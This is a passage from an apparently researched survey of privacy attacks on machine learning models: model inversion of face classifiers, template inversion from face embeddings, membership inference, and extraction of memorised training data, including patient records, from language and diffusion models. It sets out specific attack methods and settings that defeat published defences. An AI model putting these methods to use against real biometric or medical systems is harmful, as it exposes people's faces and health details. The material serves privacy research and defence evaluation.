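Gemini accepted at most about 80% of the faces in any set-up. The usual score, which comes from a second classifier, also overstates how much newer attacks improve on older ones. With Flickr faces, PLG-MI beats the older KED-MI by 46 points according to the second classifier but by only 10 according to Gemini. In the Plug & Play test, the second classifier accepted 95% of the faces that Gemini accepted and 90% of those that Gemini rejected, so its answers gave almost no information about likeness.

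Ho and colleagues attribute this to adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to fool a network. A familiar example is a photograph altered slightly so that the network mislabels it. Inversion can accidentally produce another kind, an image that looks nothing like a person but that the network still labels with that person's name. Networks trained on the same people for the same task tend to share weaknesses, so an image that fools the target network often fools the second classifier too.

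To test this explanation, Ho and colleagues compared the Plug & Play faces that didn't resemble the target with an equal number of real photographs of strangers, each given a random name from FaceScrub. The second classifier assigned the target's name to 89.04% of the failed reconstructions, but the random name to only 0.94% of the strangers. Such errors are rare on real photographs, so the optimisation must have added something to the reconstructions that leads the classifier to choose the target's name.

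The reconstructions could still partly resemble the target. The attack pushed every reconstruction towards the target, whereas nobody chose the strangers for their resemblance to anyone. The classifier might accept a face with the right jaw and the wrong nose while Gemini rejects it, and that face would still reveal the target's jaw. Photographs of people who look like the target would have been a stricter control.

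Gemini also makes mistakes. Four people judged each of 300 reconstructions, and Ho and colleagues kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95% of the faces that people accepted and 23% of those that people rejected, so the 28% figure is more likely to be too high than too low. In another comparison with human judgement, the second classifier accepted 44% of the faces that people rejected, while Gemini accepted 15%. The second classifier therefore does accept many faces it should reject, but how many depends heavily on the attack, with a false-positive rate that ranges from 41% to 99% when Gemini is the reference.

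### How the defences work

Several defences change how the developer trains the network, so that it still recognises people but is harder to invert. Wang, Zhang and Jia (2020), in *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Mutual Information Regularization*, argue that such a defence has to protect more than the training photographs, because a reconstruction that matches some other photograph of the target exposes her just as much. Their method, MID, adds a penalty to the training loss:

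loss = prediction error + λ × I(photograph; prediction)

I is the mutual information, which measures how much the prediction reveals about the photograph, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Mutual information is too hard to compute exactly for a neural network, so MID adds randomness to an internal layer and penalises an estimate of how much that layer reveals about the photograph. The layer reveals at least as much as the prediction does.

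A classifier is useless unless its prediction depends on the photograph, so this penalty works against accuracy. Peng, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *Bilateral Dependency Optimization*, found that raising the weight of a similar penalty from 5 to 20 reduced a face classifier's accuracy from about 85% to 0.15%. Their own defence, BiDO, applies two terms to every internal layer Z:

loss = prediction error + λ₁ × Σ d(photograph, Z) − λ₂ × Σ d(Z, name)

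Here d measures statistical dependence. The first sum trains each layer to keep little information about the photograph, and the second trains it to keep the information that identifies the person.

TL-DMI starts from a network already trained on public images and trains only its later layers on the private faces. *Model Inversion Robustness* (2024) shows that attack accuracy falls as the developer updates fewer parameters on private data. According to *Rank Matters* (2024), the reasoning is that inversion depends more on the early layers and classification more on the last ones.

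Negative label smoothing changes the labels used to train the network. If a classifier knows three people, the usual training label for a photograph of the first is (1, 0, 0). With a smoothing factor of −0.3, it becomes (1.2, −0.1, −0.1), which penalises any confidence in the other two. The network ends up extremely confident almost everywhere, including far from any real photograph, so the attacker's search reaches a high score before it reaches the right face. In a two-dimensional toy example, the search finished after 53 steps instead of 763 and ended far from the training data. On FaceScrub, Plug & Play's success fell from 94.3% to 14.3%, while the network's own accuracy fell from 94.9% to 91.5%. Ordinary positive smoothing, which many developers use to improve accuracy, raised the attack's success on CelebA from 82% to 93%.

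RoLSS removes some of a network's skip connections, which are shortcuts that carry signals past a few layers. *On the Vulnerability of Skip Connections to Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) reports that removing the skip connections in the last stage makes inversion less successful. A milder version keeps these connections but multiplies their signal by a small factor, such as 0.2. MIDRE, from *Random Erasing vs. Model Inversion* (2024), blanks out random parts of each training photograph. As a result, the network's internal features for a reconstructed face no longer match its features for the person's real photographs.

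Liu and Chen (2024), in *Trap-MID*, set a trap for the attacker. They create a faint pattern for each name and blend it into training photographs:

altered photograph = (1 − α) × photograph + α × pattern

The network learns to give that name to any face containing the pattern. In one FaceScrub version, α is 0.007, so the pattern makes up less than 1% of the image. An attacker looking for a high score may find the pattern instead of the person's features. Because the attacker's generator produces only natural-looking images, Liu and Chen also train the patterns to be hard to detect. They prove that more reliable and more natural patterns make the trap more attractive, but say they can't guarantee that the trap will always work.

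### Do the first three defences limit information?

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* tested the theory behind MID, BiDO and TL-DMI. By BiDO's measure, a network trained with BiDO depended on its training photographs slightly more than an undefended one did. When the researchers changed the penalty's weight so that the measure fell sharply in three of four places in the network, attack accuracy rose from 78.0% to 81.5%.

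They also deleted about 98% of the pixels in every photograph before training. Plug & Play still succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 63% against an undefended network of similar accuracy trained on whole photographs. The few remaining pixels were enough to tell people apart, and the attacker's generator filled in the rest of the face.

In a third experiment, the researchers shuffled the names on the photographs, which forced the network to memorise each photograph. The attack produced faces far from those in the photographs. This is only weak evidence that memorisation is safe, because each shuffled class mixed many people and so had no single face to reconstruct. A membership test might still have worked.

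### What happens when the attacker adapts

Researchers often test these defences by running the Plug & Play attack with its published settings. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, kept the trained networks and the face generator the same and changed only two of the attack's settings. They replaced the hyperbolic loss with a logarithmic one, either plain or with negative smoothing, and increased the learning rate, which controls the size of each step, tenfold. Negative smoothing in the attack's loss keeps the gradient from vanishing as the target's probability approaches 1.

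They also scored the same faces with an adversarially trained classifier. Its training photographs have small alterations chosen to mislead it, so it has to rely on features that survive them. The table shows attack accuracy on FaceScrub for one architecture. "Adapted" is the best result from the standard attack and the two new ones.

| Defence | Usual classifier, standard | Usual classifier, adapted | Robust classifier, standard | Robust classifier, adapted |
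|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 96.9% | 46.3% | 76.4% |
| MID | 39.1% | 59.0% | 21.9% | 36.4% |
| BiDO | 75.4% | 87.6% | 49.4% | 65.7% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% | 13.1% | 33.8% |
| Negative label smoothing | 10.5% | 69.2% | 6.9% | 47.6% |
| RoLSS | 47.4% | 63.1% | 47.0% | 58.1% |
| MIDRE | 45.6% | 70.4% | 34.3% | 55.2% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% | 23.2% | 65.5% |

The attacker gained most against negative label smoothing and Trap-MID, two defences that had mainly obstructed one version of the search. Struppek and colleagues had tried other losses and other learning rates against negative label smoothing but, as Smith and colleagues point out, never changed both at once.

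Networks trained with any defence in the table still leak less than an undefended network under the adapted attack, and the changes don't always help the attacker. On CelebA, the attack's success rate against negative label smoothing rose only from 34.0% to 35.9%. Its success rate against Trap-MID rose from 9.2% to 30.2%, still far below the 69.5% for an undefended network. When Smith and colleagues made the same changes to IF-GMI, that attack got weaker against most networks, though its success rate against negative label smoothing rose from 8.7% to 53.2%.

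### Can leakage be both overstated and understated?

Ho and colleagues found that the scoring counts faces that don't resemble the target as successes, while Smith and colleagues found that the attack can stop before it has extracted all that the network leaks. Both can be right, since the standard attack might recover a recognisable face from an undefended network in 28% of attempts instead of 91%, and a defended network might leak more than that attack had found.

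Correcting the scoring alone changes how the defences compare. On one FaceScrub network, TL-DMI cut the attack's success rate from 84.7% to 34.2% when the second classifier scored it, but only from 28.7% to 25.1% when Gemini did. RoLSS did worse than TL-DMI by the second classifier's score, at 43.5%, but better by Gemini's, at 19.5%. Ho and colleagues suggest that freezing the early layers, as TL-DMI does, makes the target network less similar to the second classifier, so fewer misleading images fool both. Negative label smoothing did best by Gemini's score, at 10.5%, but these tests used the standard attack.

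The scoring objection also applies to Smith and colleagues' results, because both of their classifiers were trained to identify the same people as the target network. The robust classifier is probably harder to fool with faint patterns, but Ho and colleagues' false positives are images that differ greatly from the person, and training against small alterations doesn't guarantee that a classifier will reject them.

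Some of the increase is probably real. Smith and colleagues also measured the distance between each reconstruction and the target's photographs with FaceNet, a network trained to judge how similar faces are. For negative label smoothing, adapting the attack reduced the distance from 1.217 to 0.796, about the same as for an undefended network under the standard attack (0.806). FaceNet had not been trained to identify these particular people, so it is less likely to share the target network's weaknesses, but an image could still fool it. The 69.2% therefore doesn't measure the share of faces that a person would recognise.

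Researchers could settle this by showing people and a multimodal model the faces from the standard and adapted attacks on each defence, alongside real photographs of the target and of similar-looking strangers. The judges wouldn't know which attack had produced each face. If they picked the target much more often after the adapted attack, the defended model was still leaking the real face and the standard attack had missed it. If their success barely changed while the classifier's figure rose from 10.5% to 69.2%, the adapted attack had mostly become better at fooling classifiers. Using the multimodal model would be cheap, since Ho and colleagues paid about $21 to have Gemini judge 71,880 images.

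### Privacy and adversarial robustness

A network is adversarially robust if small, deliberate alterations to a photograph don't change its answer. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* found that MID, BiDO and TL-DMI protect privacy roughly to the extent that they make a network less robust. Robustness and ordinary accuracy together explained about 95% of the variation in attack success. The paper suggests this is because networks use two kinds of feature. Robust features, such as the shape of a nose, are meaningful to a human viewer and help an attacker reconstruct the face. Fragile features are faint patterns that also identify people reliably, but that a human viewer can't make sense of.

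To test whether this was a cause or just a correlation, the researchers trained networks to use fragile features. They altered a photograph of one person just enough for the network to see another, then trained the network to give the second person's name. They used this method on five of ten networks, chosen at random. This training reduced attack success from 84% to 6.5%. In later tests by Smith and colleagues, attack success against a network trained this way was still only 5.8% after they adapted the attack, and the network's normal accuracy was 94.1%.

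The drawback is that almost any deliberate alteration to a photograph fools the defended network. If an attacker can change each pixel by 0.0005 of the brightness range, the defended network gets every photograph wrong, while an undefended one still gets 85% right. This could make impersonation easier if the network controls a door. But at 0.0025, still less than one brightness step in an ordinary image file, the undefended network gets only 5% right, so the defence may add little risk to a system that was already easy to fool.

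Smith and colleagues argue that the trade-off is general. The original formula explained 32% of the variation among defences and training methods it hadn't been fitted to. Refitting it on a different set of networks raised this to 60%, still with the standard attack and the usual classifier. A new formula, using the adapted attack and the robust classifier, explained 74%, so these better measurements account for less than half of the total improvement.

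Scoring with the robust classifier may also bias the results towards the theory. For one adversarially trained network, the usual classifier recognised 43.0% of the reconstructions, while the robust one recognised 90.1% of the same images. Smith and colleagues conclude that the usual score misses much of the leak. But this network and the robust classifier were trained in the same way on the same people, and Ho and colleagues warn about this kind of similarity. The FaceNet distance between the reconstructions and the real photographs was slightly larger for this network than for an undefended one (0.849 compared with 0.806). The randomised experiment is stronger evidence for the trade-off than the formula is.

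### Quantised models

Developers often quantise a finished network to make it smaller and faster, which means storing its numbers with 8 or 4 bits instead of 32. Each value v becomes the nearest multiple of a step size s:

rounded value = s × round(v / s)

Quantisation rounds a model's values, and a small change in a value usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks*, ran the white-box attack PLG-MI on two 8-bit palmprint classifiers. The gradient was zero in one, and the software couldn't calculate it in the other. A developer who tested only this attack might conclude that quantisation prevents model inversion.

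Attacks that only query the network don't need its gradient. Liu and Zhu designed a 4-bit version of a palmprint classifier to resist inversion, but the black-box reinforcement-learning attack still succeeded for 26% of targets, compared with 54% at full precision. Reducing the precision to 4 bits also lowered the classifier's accuracy from 99.0% to 96.6%. Against an iris classifier with about 4.5 bits per number, the label-only attack BREP-MI succeeded 63% of the time. An attack counted as successful only if both the target network and an independent classifier recognised the result, so these rates may include the same kind of false positive as the face scores.

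The rounding between layers may not stop white-box attackers for long either. Someone with the model file could multiply the stored weights by their step size to get ordinary numbers, rebuild the network without the rounding, and calculate gradients through that copy. Liu and Zhu left white-box attacks out of their main comparison because the gradients were blocked.

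## Recovering faces and identities from face embeddings

Plug & Play and the other attacks on face classifiers need a model that scores a photograph against a fixed list of names. Most deployed face recognition systems have no such list. The developer trains a network as a classifier and then discards the classification layer, the last part, which produced the scores. The remaining part, the extractor, turns any face, even that of a person who was not in the training data, into an embedding, which is usually a list of 512 numbers.

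### How a matching system compares faces

Öztürk and Marcel (2026), in *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry*, describe how developers train such extractors. Each person in the training data has a direction in the 512-dimensional space, and the loss pulls the embeddings of that person's photographs towards it and away from everyone else's. In ArcFace, a widely used method, the score for the correct person is:

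score = 64 × cos(θ + 0.5)

Here θ is the angle between the photograph's embedding and the person's direction. The extra 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) lowers the score, so training keeps pulling each person's embeddings closer together even after the network can tell people apart.

The finished system compares two embeddings a and b by their cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₅₁₂b₅₁₂) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

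‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The similarity is 1 if the embeddings point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In an invented example with only three numbers per embedding, an employee's enrolled embedding is (2, 1, 2) and a new photograph of her gives (1, 2, 2). Both have length 3, so the similarity is (2 + 2 + 4)/9, or 0.89. A stranger's photograph gives (2, 1, −2), which also has length 3, so its similarity to the enrolled embedding is (4 + 1 − 4)/9, or 0.11. With a threshold of 0.40, the system accepts the employee and rejects the stranger.

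Real thresholds can be lower still. *DiffUMI* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 0.40 for the older recogniser FaceNet and 0.23 for ArcFace, where each model wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the right person. Such low thresholds work because the 512-dimensional embeddings of unrelated faces are almost perpendicular. In the same study, randomly generated faces had an average similarity to real ones of 0.015 for FaceNet and 0.005 for ArcFace.

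### Enrolled people and training people

Suppose an employer buys an extractor trained on photographs of 200,000 celebrities and uses it to enrol 500 employees. Someone who steals the database of their embeddings can learn about the employees, while someone who queries or copies the extractor may learn about the celebrities.

The extractor's training photographs and the employees' embeddings need different protection. If the developer had trained the extractor on synthetic faces, no celebrity's photographs could leak from it, but someone who stole an employee's embedding could still try to reconstruct her face from it. Wang and colleagues reconstructed the faces of people in Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test collection, although neither the recognisers nor the attacker's face generator had been trained on LFW.

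### Reconstructing an enrolled face

An embedding stored for matching is also called a template, and reconstructing a face from it is called template inversion. The law gives organisations a reason to keep templates instead of photographs. *LBFTI* (Shen, Gan and Xia, 2026) cites the EU's data-minimisation rule and Chinese rules from 2025 that restrict the storage of raw face images and direct organisations to use extracted features. Storing templates protects people only if the templates are hard to invert.

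The attacker needs a leaked embedding, perhaps from a stolen database, and query access to the extractor that produced it, but no photograph of the target. The attacker sends the extractor many public photographs of other people, records their embeddings, and trains a second network, the inverter, to reconstruct each photograph from its embedding. LBFTI, one such inverter, learned from 70,000 Flickr photographs. Its loss compares each reconstruction with the original by embedding, pixels, texture, shape, and 40 facial attributes.

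Shen and colleagues describe the attack as black-box, but minimising the difference between embeddings normally requires gradients from the extractor. An attacker can compute these for an extractor that anyone can download, but might not be able to for one that a company keeps on its own servers.

Researchers usually measure success by whether a recogniser accepts the reconstruction as the target. They compare the reconstruction with the photograph that produced the leaked embedding or, in a harder test, with other photographs of the same person. The table gives LBFTI's success from ArcFace embeddings when each recogniser wrongly accepts 0.1% of strangers. LBFTI was trained against ArcFace but not the other three recognisers. AgeDB contains photographs of the same people at very different ages.

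| Recogniser judging the face | LFW, same photograph | LFW, other photographs | AgeDB, same photograph | AgeDB, other photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 99.9% | 95.1% | 99.1% | 33.0% |
| ElasticFace | 99.4% | 94.1% | 85.7% | 24.9% |
| AdaFace | 86.0% | 74.8% | 45.9% | 8.3% |
| FaceNet | 80.7% | 59.5% | 57.0% | 14.3% |

The inverter thus recovers features that other recognisers also use, though some of its success is specific to ArcFace. The low figures in the last column may partly reflect ageing, since real photographs of the same person taken decades apart are also harder to match.

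People could often recognise the faces too. Shen and colleagues showed 156 people LBFTI reconstructions, each with four real photographs, and the participants picked the right photograph 92% of the time. The wrong options were random people, who may have looked nothing like the target. Wang and colleagues gave ten participants a harder test, with wrong options that a recogniser scored as fairly similar to the target. The participants picked the right person out of three about 80% of the time. When asked whether a reconstruction and a photograph showed the same person, they were right 73% of the time.

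These results are stronger than Gemini's 28% acceptance rate for Plug & Play's reconstructions from a face classifier, although the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. A likely reason is that an embedding describes one face in 512 numbers, whereas a classifier holds only the information that distinguishes the people in its training data.

### Other inverters and unfamiliar extractors

Wang and colleagues' attack, DiffUMI, uses an existing diffusion model, which turns random noise into a face, instead of training an inverter. It adjusts the noise until the face's embedding is close to the leaked one. With white-box access to ArcFace, its LFW reconstructions matched other photographs of the target 94.7% of the time, averaged over four recognisers including ArcFace, compared with 99.6% for real photographs. These figures use the more lenient thresholds of 0.23 to 0.40, so they aren't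 comparable with LBFTI's. The search stops at a similarity of 0.98 or 0.99, because beyond that it tends to add patterns that raise the target recogniser's similarity score without making the face more like the person.

Han, Li and Denzler (2026), in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, start from a public generator that already turns one recogniser's embeddings into faces. They train a small network to translate the leaked system's embeddings into that recogniser's. This needs no gradients from the leaked system, so it works with black-box access. For one ordinary extractor, four other recognisers, each set to wrongly accept 1% of strangers, accepted 84% of the reconstructions on average. Without the translation, they accepted 7.5%. When the attacker had less than 30% of the embedding's numbers, ArcFace still accepted about a third of the reconstructions.

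Both studies also attacked recognisers presented as protecting privacy because they hide or scramble the photograph before the extractor processes it. This does little to protect enrolled people if the embedding still identifies them. On LFW, Wang and colleagues' attack had success rates of 84% and 93% against two of these recognisers, compared with 75% against the unprotected FaceNet. Han and colleagues' attack had success rates of 68% to 84% against four.

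An inverter usually fails on embeddings from an extractor it was not trained on, because two separately trained networks can represent the same face with completely different numbers. *GMoE-FTI* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four inverters trained on ArcFace with embeddings from other extractors. Recognisers set to wrongly accept 1% of strangers accepted about 1% of the reconstructions, so the inverters did no better than chance.

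The inverter GMoE-FTI combines five networks, each trained on a different type of extractor, and weights them according to which type the leaked embedding resembles. For embeddings from six extractors it wasn't trained on, recognisers accepted 25% to 37% of its reconstructed faces as matches for the original photograph, and 15% to 17% as matches for other photographs of the same person, at a false-accept rate of 0.1%. A thief who doesn't know which extractor produced a stolen database can therefore recover some identities, but has a much better chance with access to that extractor.

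Recogniser scores can still be a poor guide to appearance. In the GMoE-FTI comparison, faces from DSCasConv, an older inverter, matched other photographs of the target 98% of the time on ArcFace embeddings, compared with 63% to 70% for three inverters built on StyleGAN3. Yet Han and colleagues describe DSCasConv's faces as visibly blurry.

### Template protection and its cost

Template protection transforms an embedding before storage so that the system can still match it but a thief can't easily recover the original. Protected templates should also be unlinkable, meaning that a thief can't tell when two templates made with different keys belong to the same person. One approach compares embeddings while they are encrypted, which takes more computation and requires someone to guard the decryption key.

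PolyProtect is a cheaper method. Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel (2026), in *A Deeper Dive into the Irreversibility of PolyProtect*, studied it for humanitarian aid distribution, where nobody can guarantee the safety of a decryption key. It replaces each group of five embedding values with one number:

p = c₁v₁^e₁ + c₂v₂^e₂ + c₃v₃^e₃ + c₄v₄^e₄ + c₅v₅^e₅

The key consists of the coefficients c, which are nonzero whole numbers from −50 to 50, and the exponents e, which are the numbers 1 to 5 in random order. For example, if the values are (0.1, −0.2, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1), the coefficients are (20, −10, 5, 40, −30) and the exponents are (2, 1, 3, 5, 4), then the five terms are 0.2, 2, 0.135, 0.0004 and −0.003, which add up to about 2.33. Many other sets of five values would give the same sum.

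If the groups don't overlap, 512 values become 103 numbers, far too few to determine the original embedding. If each group shares four values with the next, the result has 508 numbers, which retain much more information. More overlap improves matching but has traditionally made inversion easier.

How much accuracy is lost also depends on the extractor. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues compared two extractors that were about equally accurate without protection. With PolyProtect, one became significantly less accurate than the other because its embeddings contained larger values, and raising large values to high powers magnifies the differences between photographs of the same person. For example, the fifth power of 2 is 32 and that of 2.2 is about 52, so a 10% difference grows to about 60%. Normalising the embeddings before applying PolyProtect recovered much of the lost accuracy.

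To test security, the researchers assumed that a thief knows both the key and the protected template and runs a program to search for a matching embedding. A program that measures closeness by cosine similarity worked better than the one in the original PolyProtect study, and it sometimes succeeded against random keys. They therefore test each candidate key with this attack before using it, and discard the key if the attack succeeds. This screening makes the same attack much harder, but it can't guarantee that a different attack will fail.

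Giving each person a separate key also prevents an aid agency from detecting when someone enrols twice, because the two protected templates won't match. Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel (2026), in *Is it Possible to Generate Irreversible PolyProtected Templates from Face Embeddings*, found three ways to choose a single system-wide key that still resisted their search program. One was to test candidate keys on random numbers instead of real embeddings.

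A shared key may be riskier against a trained inverter, because the inverter can learn to undo the transformation from many examples. Han and colleagues trained their translator on embeddings protected by three methods. They gave each person a separate PolyProtect key, but used the same random seed for everyone in MLP-Hash, which normally gives each user a different one. The table shows how often each recogniser accepted the reconstructions at a false-accept rate of 1%. The second column is a control where the generator received unprotected embeddings without translation.

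| Recogniser | Control | No protection | PolyProtect | SlerpFace | MLP-Hash, shared seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileFace | 7.5% | 98.3% | 50.3% | 79.4% | 82.1% |
| ElasticFace | 4.2% | 90.7% | 7.1% | 9.3% | 54.7% |
| GhostFaceNet | 5.1% | 66.5% | 5.6% | 7.8% | 56.5% |
| ArcFace | 11.4% | 76.9% | 15.4% | 15.4% | 71.6% |

For three of the recognisers, PolyProtect and SlerpFace reduced the attack's success to near the control level. MobileFace, a small network designed for phones, still accepted at least half of the faces. MLP-Hash with a shared seed gave much less protection. PolyProtect with a shared key might also fail this way, so an agency should test it against a trained inverter before relying on it.

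### Testing whether a person was in the training data

Without the classification layer, an attacker has no confidence score or loss to use in a membership test, and may not have the exact photographs used in training. *User-Level Membership Inference Attack against Metric Embedding Learning* (Li, Rezaei and Liu, 2022) therefore tests whether any photographs of a person were in the training data. Training pulls each person's embeddings together, so a tight cluster suggests that the person was included. The attack worked even with photographs of included people that the developer had not used for training.

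Öztürk and Marcel measured this effect in July 2026 by training 180 extractors, one for every combination of three network sizes, three loss functions, four training lengths and five numbers of people. The largest number was all 205,990 people in the public WebFace4M collection. The simplest of their four measures is the average cosine similarity across all pairs of a person's photographs. If three photographs have pairwise similarities of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, the score is 0.75.

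They reported the AUC, the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. The table gives the range across the nine combinations of network and loss function after the longest training. All non-members came from WebFace4M too.

| People in the training data | Best single measure | All four measures combined |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 |
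| 10,000 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.99–1.00 |
| 50,000 | 0.79–0.86 | 0.85–0.92 |
| 100,000 | 0.64–0.73 | 0.68–0.80 |

The number of people in the training data had the largest effect on leakage, followed by the length of training. Network size mattered little overall, but with 100,000 people the largest network had a combined AUC of about 0.80 and the smallest about 0.70. When the developer used all 205,990 people, no one was left outside the training data for a fair comparison, so the study doesn't show how much a larger commercial system would leak.

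AUC is an average, and like average accuracy it can hide how confidently an attacker could identify anyone. If the scores of members and non-members followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.99 would mean a true-positive rate of about 58% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while an AUC of 0.80 would mean only about 3%. The combined test was trained on people whose membership was already known, and two of its measures use the developer's training settings, so it is better suited to an auditor checking whether a company used someone's photographs than to an outsider. More powerful tests might reveal more, since these four measures use only the shape of the cluster.

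The choice of non-members can make a leak look larger than it is. Öztürk and Marcel compared frontal photographs of 500 people with a mixture of frontal and profile photographs of the same people. None of the 500 were in the training data, but the profile views spread out their clusters and made them look even less like members. With 100,000 people in the training data, this difference in photographs alone would raise the AUC by 0.26, while training itself raised it only 0.21 above chance.

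Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which keep internal values in a steady range and store running averages of them from training. An attacker with white-box access can use these averages to test whether a photograph was in the training set. *Inference Attacks Against Face Recognition Model without Classification Layers* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured how far a photograph's internal values lie from the averages. An attacker without any of the training photographs could correctly tell whether a particular photograph was among them 83% to 87% of the time, when half the photographs tested came from the training set. On one network, averaging each photograph's values with those of its mirror image raised accuracy from 63% to 87%.

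Huang and colleagues then used the test to reconstruct training faces, by searching a face generator for images that the test rated as likely members. The attacker can't choose whose face to recover. To score the results, the researchers used the discarded classification layer to name the person each face most resembled, and a separate classifier agreed in 10% of cases. The faces scored 7% before the search began, so the search added less than 3 points. When the attacker could also use the classification layer during the attack, the score was 25%.

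## Patient records repeated by generative and sequence models

Face classifiers and extractors return scores, names or embeddings, so an attacker has to reconstruct a face from them. A generative model returns text, an image or a medical history, any of which can contain part of a training record even when nobody is attacking the model. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues found a memorised passage in at least one of 1,000 text samples that OpenAI had published from its language model GPT-3.

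A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps:

P(passage) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

Training raises the probability that a model assigns to passages in its training data. A model learns to write clinical notes this way, by picking up phrases that appear in thousands of them, such as "no chest pain". If it also learns a sentence that appears in only one patient's file, it may be able to repeat the file. Models of coded health records work in the same way, but their tokens stand for diagnoses, drugs, test results and gaps in time, while the tokens in genomic models are letters of DNA or short runs of them. Diffusion models, which make images, start from random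 noise and remove it step by step.

### How extraction works

Carlini and colleagues attacked GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 GB of text from the web. They did not look for any particular person's data.

1. The attacker has the model write a large number of passages.
2. The attacker ranks the passages by how unexpectedly confident the model is, for example by dividing each passage's probability under GPT-2 by its probability under a different language model. A common phrase is probable under both, so it ranks low. A stranger's phone number is probable only under a model that has memorised it.
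3. The researchers check the top-ranked passages against the training data.

Researchers combined three ways of generating text from GPT-2 with six ways of ranking it, and took 100 passages from each combination. Of these 1,800 passages, more than 600 were word-for-word copies of training text, and in the best combination 67% were. One contained a person's name, address, email address, phone number and fax number. GPT-2 was barely overfitted: its loss was only about 10% lower on its training text than on new text.

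Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, adapted the attack to image generators, which don't report probabilities. A diffusion model normally produces a different image each time it is given the same caption, because it starts from different noise. If it keeps producing the same image, it has probably memorised that image. The researchers took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images in the training data of Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, and generated 500 images from each. They flagged a caption if at least ten of its images were nearly identical.

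Researchers recovered more than 100 near-copies of training images from Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen, including photographs of private and public individuals. That is a small number from 175 million generated images, but the definition of a copy was strict. A prompt for Barack Obama produced a recognisable picture of him that didn't count because it matched no single training photograph. In smaller experiments, diffusion models leaked more than twice as much training data as generative adversarial networks.

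### Memory or medical knowledge?

A model can often guess a patient's diagnosis from other details, which is almost impossible with a stranger's phone number. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* gives the example of a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, for whom a good model should suggest tuberculosis. But if the same patient reports only high blood pressure and knee pain, and the model suggests tuberculosis because his record in the training data mentions it, the model has leaked that record.

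The paper tested EHRMamba2, a model trained on MIMIC-IV, a public collection of de-identified US hospital records. The researchers gave the model the start of a patient's history, removed any direct mention of a sensitive diagnosis, and generated many continuations. They counted a disclosure if the diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of the continuations. The model never reached that threshold when given only the patient's age. When given the first 50 codes, it reached the threshold for mental-health diagnoses in 202 cases, and the diagnosis was correct in 72% of them.

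Neither figure measures how much the model has memorised. In one case it predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of one type of immune cell, which a doctor would also treat as a possible sign of HIV. In another it predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old who had come to the emergency department with a history of falls. The researchers flagged this second case as possible memorisation, but heavy drinking can cause falls, so the model may have inferred the alcohol abuse from that history.

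They then changed the patient's age and ran the test again. They expected a prediction memorised from one person to disappear and one based on a general medical pattern to persist at similar ages. Two correct predictions, of hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, persisted. This test can mislead because real medical patterns also depend on age, and a model might still recognise a patient from the rest of the history.

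A more reliable method, used in the warfarin study, is to run the same attack on held-out patients, whose records the developer didn't use for training. If the two groups are otherwise alike, only the attack's extra success on the training patients is a leak about individuals.

Researchers can also plant canaries, which are random artificial records or labels, in the training data. Medical knowledge can't predict a random label, so a model that recovers it more often than chance must have memorised it. For longer canaries, a common measure is exposure:

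exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the planted one)

The rank comes from sorting all possible canaries by their probability under the model. If there are 1,024 possibilities and the planted one ranks first, its exposure is 10. If it ranks 512th, about the rank expected by chance, its exposure is 1.

### Clinical notes

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned Llama 3, a general language model with 8 billion parameters, to diagnose patients. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data, in this case 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health System that still contained names and dates. The researchers then gave the model the start of each record and checked whether its continuation included at least 30 consecutive tokens from the rest of that record.

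| Length of the prompt | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| 200 tokens | 0.7% | 17.3% |
| 500 tokens | 7.2% | 28.2% |

A control is necessary because even a model that had not been fine-tuned on the records sometimes matched 30 tokens when given a long prompt (middle column). It probably did so by following standard wording or copying from the prompt.

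Across 10,000 outputs, the fine-tuned model reproduced 3,192 identifiers that also appeared in the patients' records: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Some of these may not be memorized details about a patient. The model could have guessed an age correctly by chance, and a name may belong to a doctor who signed many reports. When the researchers read 200 outputs that overlapped substantially with the originals, they found 30 identifiers that the detection software had missed and 98 other sensitive details, such as a history of substance abuse. Automatically removing identifiers before training would therefore probably have left some of this material in the data.

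An attacker who holds the first 500 tokens of a patient's record already knows a lot about the patient. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) tested attackers who know less. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a general model with 9 billion parameters, on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients at 192 family practices in the United States. Every patient had at least one sensitive diagnosis, and the notes contained the patients' names.

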